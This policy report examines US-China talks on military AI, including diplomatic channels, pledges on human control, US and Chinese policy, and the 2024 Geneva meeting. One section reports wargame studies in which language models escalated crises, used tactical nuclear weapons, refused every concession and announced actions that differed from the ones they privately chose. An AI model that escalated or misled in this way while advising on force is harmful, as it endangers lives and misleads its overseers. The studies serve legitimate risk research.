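# US-China dialogue on military AI: government talks, leaders' pledges and military communication

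## What the two governments could discuss, and through which channels

The United States and China discuss military uses of artificial intelligence at meetings between their presidents, in talks between civilian officials, and on the sidelines of contacts between their armed forces. These discussions have produced two pledges, neither based on a text that both governments signed. In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that President Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions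 should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Military AI means any AI that armed forces use, from software that advises a commander to a weapon that picks its own target. Human control is the requirement that a person rather than a machine make a given decision. The two governments have published no shared definition of human control, so one official may use the phrase to mean that a person approves every shot, while another may mean that a person approved the system before it went into service.

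### Three uses of military AI

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, advise leaders, and authorise and transmit nuclear orders. AI could be used in any of these tasks. For example, a program could read infrared satellite data and report to duty officers that a missile has probably left its silo. A president with only minutes to decide would have little else to go on, so a false alarm could do great harm even if a human gives every order.

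A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one screen and marks objects that may be targets. An officer then chooses whether to strike. How much control the officer has depends on factors such as how many suggestions arrive in an hour and how long the officer has to check each one, which can't be learned from a description of the software.

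An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, is a drone that circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives onto the transmitter. Its operators choose the area and the moment of launch, but nobody approves the particular radar it hits.

The same software can have more than one of these uses. A program that recognises vehicles in pictures can suggest a target to an officer or steer a drone into it, and a decision-support system can be part of nuclear command and control. Negotiators therefore make more progress by asking which decision a program is involved in than what kind of program it is.

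### The channels

The table gives the normal working of each channel. The times are rough, and all of them assume that both governments want to talk.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it can commit a government to | How quickly it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' meetings | The two presidents and a few ministers | Any political pledge, and instructions to ministries to negotiate; a treaty still needs ratification | Months to prepare a meeting, days or less to arrange a call |
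| Government AI talks | Diplomats, economic and technology officials, technical staff | Exchanges about risks and testing, and warnings of AI incidents; limits on the armed forces only with the leaders' or defence ministries' consent | Months between rounds; the AI incident channel should be faster but has no published procedure |
| Defence-ministry talks | Ministers, chiefs of staff and policy officials | Meeting schedules, communication procedures, memoranda between the ministries | Weeks or months for a meeting, days for a video call |
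| Operational military contacts and hotlines | Regional commanders, naval and air officers, duty officers | The conduct of ships and aircraft under existing rules; no new policy | Minutes to hours by telephone or radio; regular meetings twice a year |
| Unofficial expert meetings | Scholars, former officials, retired officers | Nothing; they supply ideas and draft wording | Weeks or months; no role in a crisis |

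Only the presidents can commit a whole government. In 2026 they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and a fourth meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A summit gives officials a deadline but leaves very little time for any one subject. Trump told reporters after the September meeting that he and Xi had not spent long on AI, and that most of that conversation was about his decision to rename it "super intelligence", according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

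Civilian officials from the two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева* described the meeting, citing Chinese radio. This report refers to the talks announced in May and September 2026 as the 2026 AI dialogue. Washington calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. They are accompanied by the AI incident channel, a direct line for warning the other government of serious AI incidents. Nobody can yet estimate how fast the channel will be. VietNamNet noted that in the days after the September summit, neither government had explained what counts as an incident or which agency would use the line.

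Foreign ministries also have arms control talks, which matter particularly for nuclear command and control. Kuramitsu (2024) reports in *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* that arms control officials met in Washington in November 2023, the first such meeting in nearly five years. Mallory Stewart, who led the US delegation, admitted afterwards that the meeting had brought little substantive progress. China suspended the talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan.

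The military channels are the regular meetings, calls and hotlines between the two armed forces and defence ministries. One of them, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, brings together senior defence officials from both countries, whose rank limits what the talks can settle. Kuramitsu reports that in January 2024 Michael Chase, a US deputy assistant secretary of defence, met Major General Song Yanchao, a deputy director in the office that handles foreign contacts for China's Central Military Commission. Officials at that level can explain policy and plan the year's meetings, but they can't change policy. The Commission, which Xi chairs, commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Chinese defence minister doesn't command the PLA, so he doesn't have the same powers as his nominal counterpart, the US defence secretary. The chiefs of staff, who are more senior than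 the officials at the coordination talks, have also been in contact. General Charles Q. Brown and General Liu Zhenli spoke by video in December 2023.

A newer body, the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, deals with how the two militaries would communicate before and during a crisis. It held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry said the officers discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed and how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation.

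The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998 provides a more operational channel, in which officers meet to review safety at sea and in the air. For the November 2026 session in Shanghai, the US side sent people from its Indo-Pacific Command, Pacific Fleet, Air Force and Coast Guard as well as the Pentagon, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Officers at these meetings discuss past encounters case by case, which the Chinese navy said helps front-line forces behave more safely and professionally, in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. Because the officers meet on fixed dates, the MMCA is of little use immediately after a collision.

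In a crisis, the two militaries need a direct line with someone in authority at each end. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads the Indo-Pacific Command, met General Yang Zhibin of the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, in Canada in late August 2026. Their first meeting ended a two-year gap in contact at that level, according to UDN's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成*, a Taiwanese report that draws on Hong Kong newspapers. People familiar with the matter described a plan for crisis communication between presidents, ministers and front-line commanders. The direct line between Paparo's and Yang's commands was the most important part, according to World Journal's *北京稱中美將簽軍事備忘錄 沒說是否建立新熱線 華府未證實*. However, UDN adds that existing arrangements have not always got the two sides talking during a crisis. In August 2022, China cancelled the talks between regional commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination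 Talks and the MMCA meetings.

Unofficial meetings, which diplomats call "Track 2", are useful because they bind nobody. A retired general can try out a definition of human control that a serving general could not mention without clearance. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Meetings that serving officials join in a private capacity are usually called "Track 1.5", and ideas from them can reach government more directly.

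None of these channels is clearly responsible for military AI. The September 2026 summit assigned the AI dialogue to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, but neither government's published description mentions armed forces. The MMCA meetings deal with ships and aircraft. The officials who know most about AI models are therefore in separate talks from the officers who command weapons. Anyone preparing talks on military AI has to bring defence officials into the AI dialogue, put AI on the agenda of the defence talks, or get the presidents to order one or the other. In an emergency, communication might move between channels anyway. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that news of an AI incident involving nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly.

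### The forms a commitment can take

The weakest form is a declaration by one side, which the other government need not agree to or even know about. For example, in its list of results from the September 2026 summit, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua added after the eight points that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The White House left this out of its own list, and according to UDN, neither the Pentagon nor the Indo-Pacific Command had publicly confirmed it by 27 September. A reader can recognise a one-sided declaration by checking whether the same claim is missing from the other government's own publications. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen pledge is another example.

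Parallel readouts come next. Each government publishes its own account of a meeting, so there are two texts even if officials compared drafts beforehand. The summit readouts on AI show how close the two texts can be. Xinhua listed a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next exchange in November 2026 and a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as summarised in The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026), had the same three elements, but with the next exchange "by" November. It also said the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese list used "AI".

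Readers should treat, at most, the points that appear in both governments' readouts as common ground, and even that agreement may be thin. After the May summit in Beijing, both governments said they wanted strategic stability. Liu (2026) compared the two accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that the governments meant different things by the term, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. When the wording of a sentence matters, the Chinese account is worth reading in Chinese, since Beijing's English version is a translation.

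A joint statement is a single text that both governments issue. Officials have to agree on every word, including the translation, and either leave out their disagreements or state both positions. The best-known examples are the three Joint Communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, which cover US-China relations and Taiwan. The White House still cited them in its account of the Lima meeting, so a joint statement can matter for decades without being a treaty. Readers can identify a joint statement by finding the same document on both governments' websites, under a title such as "Joint Statement". The phrase "the two leaders affirmed" isn't evidence of one, because it is also common in readouts.

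A memorandum of understanding sets out procedures and who will carry them out. Ministries or armed forces usually sign it, and most memoranda create political rather than legal duties. In 2014 the two defence establishments concluded one memorandum on safe behaviour when ships and aircraft meet and another on notifying each other of major military activities, and in 2015 they added an annex on encounters in the air. These are confidence-building measures, steps such as notification or a hotline that lower the risk of misreading without limiting forces. A memorandum has signatures, a date and operating details such as which office calls which, about what, and how soon. Beijing's announcement about the new memorandum included none of this. As UDN noted, it left open whether the document would create a hotline, set rules for existing lines or define the events that trigger a consultation.

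The MMCA provides for consultation. Although it is called an agreement, it does not limit what either navy may own or where it may sail.

A treaty binds both states under international law. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate before ratifying one. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification. A treaty normally has numbered articles, including provisions for entry into force and withdrawal. An arms control treaty usually also defines the weapons it covers and sets out how each side can check on the other. The United States and China have no bilateral treaty that limits weapons. At the September summit, Trump was still arguing for arms control negotiations with Russia and China to begin, according to The Tribune.

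### Chronology, 1998 to December 2026

- January 1998: The United States and China sign the MMCA.
- 2014: The two defence establishments conclude memoranda on encounters at sea and in the air and on notifying major military activities.
- August 2022: China cancels several regular military talks, including the MMCA meetings, after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan.
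- November 2023: Biden and Xi, meeting near San Francisco, decide to resume regular military talks.
- 8–9 January 2024: The Defense Policy Coordination Talks resume at the Pentagon.
- 14 May 2024: Officials hold the first government AI talks in Geneva.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi, in Beijing, agree to hold government talks on AI.
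- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington; the two governments agree on the 2026 AI dialogue and the AI incident channel.
- 2–3 November 2026: The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group holds its fourth meeting, in Washington.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent reports a pledge on military AI the next day.
- December 2026: The United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami, the planned setting for a fourth Trump–Xi meeting that year.

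## Choosing which military uses of AI to negotiate about

Even with a working channel, the US and China have to choose specific uses of AI to negotiate about, because "military AI" covers everything from payroll software to missile warning. The best candidates are uses where AI could plausibly help to start or widen a war and where the two governments already agree on something. It also helps if a promise would require the armed forces to give up little and the other side could see whether they kept it, though few uses do well on all four criteria.

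### How AI could start or widen a conflict

No public evidence shows that AI has caused a military crisis between the United States and China. The concern that it could is based on accidents with older automated systems and on reasoning about what AI would change.

A false warning of nuclear attack would be the most dangerous kind of error. If a warning program mistakes a bright flash for a missile launch, a country's leader may put forces on alert while advisers look for confirmation. The other side's leaders then see bombers and submarines moving and have to guess whether this is a precaution or the start of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

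AI might well make such mistakes rarer, because it can compare data from more sensors than a person can. But a machine-learning system learns from examples, and there are no examples of a real nuclear missile attack. Engineers have to train it on test launches and simulations, so they can't be sure how it will handle something new. False warnings also matter more for China than they used to. The Pentagon's annual reports on the PLA have described a Chinese move towards "early warning counterstrike", which means launching when sensors report an incoming attack rather than after the first warheads land.

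A person can also stay formally in charge and still leave the decision to a machine. Suppose a decision-support system marks a Chinese destroyer as about to fire and recommends striking it first. The officer sees a confidence score and a countdown, but not the raw signals behind them. If the system has been right forty times that week, approving the next recommendation is much easier than challenging it. Psychologists call this tendency to defer to machines automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

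Speed is dangerous because it leaves governments no time to talk. For example, a ship's automated defences could fire on a drone, other drones in the group could attack the ship's radar, and shore batteries could treat this as the start of a battle. Each step might take seconds. Even a working hotline would be too slow, because someone has to answer it and an interpreter has to translate. The US stock market offers a rough precedent. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive prices down and back up in little more than half an hour. A five-second automatic pause at a Chicago futures exchange helped to stop the fall, but two navies in a firefight have no equivalent mechanism.

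An uncrewed system's behaviour is also harder to interpret than a pilot's. If a drone turns towards a carrier, the ship's captain can't tell whether an operator ordered the turn, the software chose it, or the radio link failed and the drone is following a stored route, and there is no pilot aboard to ask by radio. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea while its mother ship was trying to recover it. China returned it five days later, after US protests.

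Governments can find it easier not to retaliate when the aircraft involved had no crew. After Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and remarked that it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. But commanders may also take risks with a drone, or shoot at one, when they would hold back with a crewed aircraft. One kind of error can also lead to another. If one side misreads a drone's actions and a firefight starts, a duty officer may be more likely to believe a false missile warning that night.

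### What happened when language models played national leaders

Researchers have tested parts of this by putting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of countries in simulated crises. The results matter because armed forces are interested in using such models to summarise intelligence and suggest plans.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a language model each run an invented country for 14 turns without human supervision. On each turn, a model could choose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three settings (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack). They scored actions from minus 2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear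 use.

GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the neutral setting rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Most of the other models' increases from start to finish weren't statistically significant, but no model significantly de-escalated in any setting. All of them built up their forces, although they could have disarmed. The four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm rarely used nuclear weapons. Nuclear use made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral setting, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose it. The share was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training.

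These runs had no human players, so they couldn't show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and put them in 48 teams to play a crisis game. Each team advised the US president about a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese maritime militia vessels. Three GPT models then simulated teams playing the same game.

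In the first move, the teams learned whether a new AI weapon's accuracy was high or low and whether its crew was well or poorly trained, then recommended rules for using it. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The teams then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

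The models resembled the experts in many ways. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than people to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Describing the players as "strict pacifists" rather than "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed with each other, so a commander who used such a model in place of a staff meeting would get a recommendation without the debate that is supposed to test it.

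China's behaviour significantly affected what the human experts recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. This is only one game, but it is relevant to over-trust because it suggests that telling commanders a system is unreliable may not be enough to make them use it differently.

The models in both studies are now several generations old, and some of their behaviour may be fairly easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused an earlier wargame and reported that two simple changes, which required no technical work on the model, substantially reduced escalation. This is encouraging for a military that sets up its own models carefully, but less reassuring for the other government, which can't see how they were set up.

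More recent models weren't reliably less aggressive. For *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, totalling 329 turns. Each model led one of two rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an action, and then privately chose an action that could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

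Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. In his main text, Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with something more violent, although some of his footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own decision. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something or surrendering. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

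GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This fits the worry about rushed decisions, but Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. The accident rule also resembles a real problem, because only the side that had the accident knew it was one, while its opponent saw an unexplained attack.

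### What a simulation cannot show about a command system

These percentages don't estimate how likely a real war is. In most of the games a model controlled a whole country, while in a real headquarters it would be one source of advice among many. A nuclear order also has to pass through people who check that it is genuine. A game doesn't show where in that chain someone would refuse, or how a tired officer would treat a model's recommendation.

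The researchers also wrote the options and decided what counted as losing. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and noted that it left out delays, random events and much of the history that shapes real crises. In Payne's games, defeat at the deadline was final. This gave losing players a reason to gamble, one a real president might not have. None of the experiments tested PLA officers or the models the PLA uses, and the experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study leaned towards a US perspective.

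The useful finding for negotiators is fairly narrow: general-purpose models can recommend escalation when their users don't expect it, and small changes in instructions can alter the advice. A promise about who gives the final order does not address either problem.

### US rules and programmes

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them, but the directive doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

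The US position on nuclear weapons is firmer. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use these weapons. Congress then added a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition, to the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under that statement, AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a draft of the next defence act that would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

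That ban wouldn't cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill that would cover both (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026). Like American legislators, negotiators with China will find it much easier to ban AI from giving the order than to decide how much it may contribute beforehand.

Two bills from Senator Mark Kelly deal with conventional weapons. The Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would require that commanders and operators can understand, supervise, intervene in or end the use of force, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*. Apparently, a weapon could still fire without a person approving each use if someone could stop it. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, modelled on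 aviation safety reporting. The WARP Act, which Kelly introduced with Senator Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study whether troops are losing skills they would need when AI fails.

Senator Kelly got a provision into the Senate's draft defence act, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). The draft would bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also require manual controls and records of how a system selected its targets. According to the Arms Control Association, however, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies, and the Pentagon had asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test them.

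A House bill from July would require "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop" for intentionally lethal strikes, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). So American politicians use at least three different phrases for human control, and a US delegation couldn't offer one settled definition. None of this had become law by mid-November 2026. Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final defence act, and its prospects were uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

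The Pentagon is planning to use far more autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026, five days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply such systems across the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that a four-star officer would lead it. According to Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026), it would be the twelfth combatant command, which would put it on the same organisational level as the Indo-Pacific Command.

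The autonomous warfare command doesn't exist yet, although some headlines suggest it does. Hegseth has set up Project Agincourt to work towards it, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. In a memo of 3 December, the Pentagon set a goal of establishing the command by October 2027, but support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request is a better sign of its intentions. It includes $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance, according to The Legal 500, although Congress hasn't approved that either.

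### Chinese policy and PLA writing

China set out its general position on regulating military AI in a paper it submitted to a UN weapons conference in Geneva in December 2021. It called for relevant weapon systems to stay under human control and urged governments, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. China repeated both points in its November 2025 arms control white paper. Neither document defines how much a person must know or do to be in control, so the wording commits China to less than it might seem to.

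In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also proposed a very narrow definition of these weapons. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to operate without human intervention throughout its mission and be impossible to stop once started. Even the Harpy, an Israeli drone that can find and attack radars on its own, might well fall outside this definition. Hardly any military would want a weapon that met it, so a ban on those terms would barely restrict what militaries do.

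PLA authors have written a good deal about the military advantage of faster decisions. They use the term "intelligentised warfare" for fighting in which AI helps gather information, plan and direct forces. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, collected early examples of this writing in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). In one, Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College forecast that combat would at some point become too fast for human thinking and commanders would have to hand much of the decision-making to machines. The PLA hasn't adopted this idea as policy.

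Chinese experts also worry about such systems. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that some experts doubted military AI was reliable enough and feared it could cause escalation. American officers have similar doubts, which could give negotiators a starting point.

There is less evidence about what the PLA actually fields. China displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and large underwater drones at its military parade in September 2025. The next month, Reuters reported a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that a prototype using the Chinese model DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The claim doesn't show that any PLA headquarters relies on the system.

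### What each government has signed or refused

The table compares the two governments' positions on multilateral texts. None of these texts is a treaty, and endorsing one creates no legal duty.

| Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| US-UK-French statement on human control of nuclear use, 2022 | Joined | Did not join |
| Call to action from the military AI summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
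| US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Led and endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2023 | In favour | Abstained |
| Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, late 2025 | Against | Appears to have abstained |
| Declaration from the A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

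The 2022 statement is the most useful text for anyone drafting a nuclear pledge. The three Western nuclear powers issued it for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and advice. The Lima pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China hasn't accepted the wider promise.

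The United States hasn't pressed the nuclear point consistently. The first version of its Political Declaration, in February 2023, contained similar language on nuclear weapons, but US officials dropped it from the version they opened for endorsement that November. The remaining text sets out practices such as legal review, testing and senior oversight. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024.

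The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in The Hague, produced a modest text that both the United States and China accepted. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the more detailed document from the 2024 Seoul summit. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

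UN votes also need careful reading. The 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons passed in committee by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, but it mostly asked for a report. The late-2025 resolution directly addressed the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States voted against it even though US policy already requires human control of nuclear use, so a vote against a UN text doesn't prove that a government rejects the idea in it. China's abstention on the late-2025 resolution is less certain than the other entries in the table, so anyone citing it should check the UN roll-call first.

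In September 2026, two US lawmakers urged Trump to get a commitment from Xi that humans would stay in control of nuclear launches, according to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). Xi had already affirmed this with Biden in Lima. Trump may still want his own commitment from Xi, but it would add little unless it covered more than the final decision to launch.

### Five subjects compared

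The next table rates five possible subjects for talks. Common ground means something both governments have already said or signed. Military cost is what the armed forces would have to give up. Ease of observation is how much the other side could see without access to command centres or software.

| Subject | Common ground | Military cost | Ease of observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to launch nuclear weapons | High: both presidents affirmed human control in Lima | Low: neither government has said it wants a machine to decide | Low: outsiders can't watch an order being made |
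| AI in nuclear warning and advice to leaders | Low: the US promise covers it, and China has made no comparable one | Medium: both want faster and more accurate warning | Very low: the software and data are secret |
| Decision-support systems for conventional strikes | Low: there is only Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting | High: speed is the main reason for having them | Very low: a strike looks the same with or without AI advice |
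| Conduct of uncrewed ships and aircraft near the other side's forces | Medium: the MMCA and the 2014 memoranda deal with encounters, but mainly with crewed craft in mind | Low to medium: some patrols would have to keep further away | High: radar and cameras record distance, speed and course |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Low to medium: both accept some human role but define it differently | High: both are investing heavily | Low: a drone looks the same whether or not a person picks its target |

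In the row on uncrewed craft, for example, common ground is rated "medium" because the two armed forces already have written procedures for encounters and officers who meet to review them, but would still have to agree on what a drone should do when it loses contact with its operator. How much each side would give up depends on the rule. Requiring a drone to turn away after losing contact would restrict operations very little, while a wide exclusion zone around every warship could interfere with surveillance that both navies value. Observation is rated "high" because a ship's crew can measure how close a drone came, even if they can't tell who or what was steering it.

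The common ground entries are based on documents, or for Shenzhen on one official's account, but rating them "high" or "low" is a judgement. The cost ratings are entirely judgements, because neither government has published what it would lose by accepting a limit on any of these uses. Most of the observation ratings are based on the fact that software can't be seen from outside, and inspections or shared test records could improve some of them.

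On these ratings, the conduct of uncrewed craft is the best subject to start with. Another pledge would be easiest to get on the nuclear launch decision, but a second pledge in the same words would change very little. Someone concerned mainly with severity would start with nuclear warning instead, despite its poor ratings, because an error there could do the most damage.

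## Opening government talks on AI: Geneva in 2024 and the dialogue of 2026

In November 2023, a few days before Biden and Xi met in Woodside, south of San Francisco, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons such as drones and from the control of nuclear warheads. The Hong Kong newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

According to the White House readout of 15 November, the presidents affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. China's readout listed a government dialogue on AI alongside other results, such as a working group on drugs. Neither government connected AI with weapons in these readouts.

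It's hard to tell whether the newspaper's sources were describing a draft that one side rejected or something they hoped for. The part about drones was never very likely, because neither government's policy ruled out the autonomous weapons its armed forces wanted. The nuclear part was more realistic, and Biden and Xi affirmed a version of it in Lima a year later. Someone preparing for a summit can treat such reports as a hint of what officials are discussing, but only the readouts show what the leaders were willing to endorse publicly.

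Officials needed six months to carry out the instruction to hold talks on AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, met in Bangkok in January 2024 and planned a first round of talks for the spring. In late April, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in Beijing that the round would take place within weeks.

### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the US team in Geneva on 14 May. Chhabra handled technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Commerce Department staff joined them. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. His team included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission,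 the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

Neither government named its defence ministry or armed forces among the participants. A military adviser could have attended unlisted, but nobody present could speak for either military. This mattered because the Americans wanted to discuss military AI. Before the meeting, US officials told reporters that China was using AI for military and security purposes in ways that harmed the security of the United States and its allies. They also said that US restrictions on technology exports weren't negotiable and that they didn't expect concrete results.

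Each government then published its own account. The White House described a "candid and constructive" exchange about how each country approached AI safety, and said the US side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry and had called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Neither government mentioned the other's complaint. Both accounts were positive about holding talks, but neither included a date for another meeting, a working group or a list of subjects to revisit.

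The two governments held no second round under Biden. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese account of his talks with Wang still included a plan to hold one "at an appropriate time". Trump then won the US election and took office in January 2025. Neither government announced an end to the AI talks, as China had done when it halted the arms control talks in July 2024, and neither has explained publicly why the plan lapsed.

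The election is probably part of the explanation, since Chinese officials had little reason to start something with an administration that might be gone in months. The make-up of the delegations may also have mattered. Washington sent technology specialists, while Beijing chose a diplomat who managed relations with the United States to lead its delegation. This suggests that the Chinese government saw the meeting as part of the wider relationship, in which US export restrictions were a natural subject, while the Americans wanted to discuss how to make AI systems safe. A second meeting of the same kind would have given Beijing little more than a chance to repeat its objection to those restrictions.

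### Support for each other's UN resolutions

The two governments cooperated more easily in New York that year. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote, and China was among the more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capabilities, which the United States co-sponsored. When Biden and Xi met in Lima, the White House listed this mutual support among the results of their contacts on AI.

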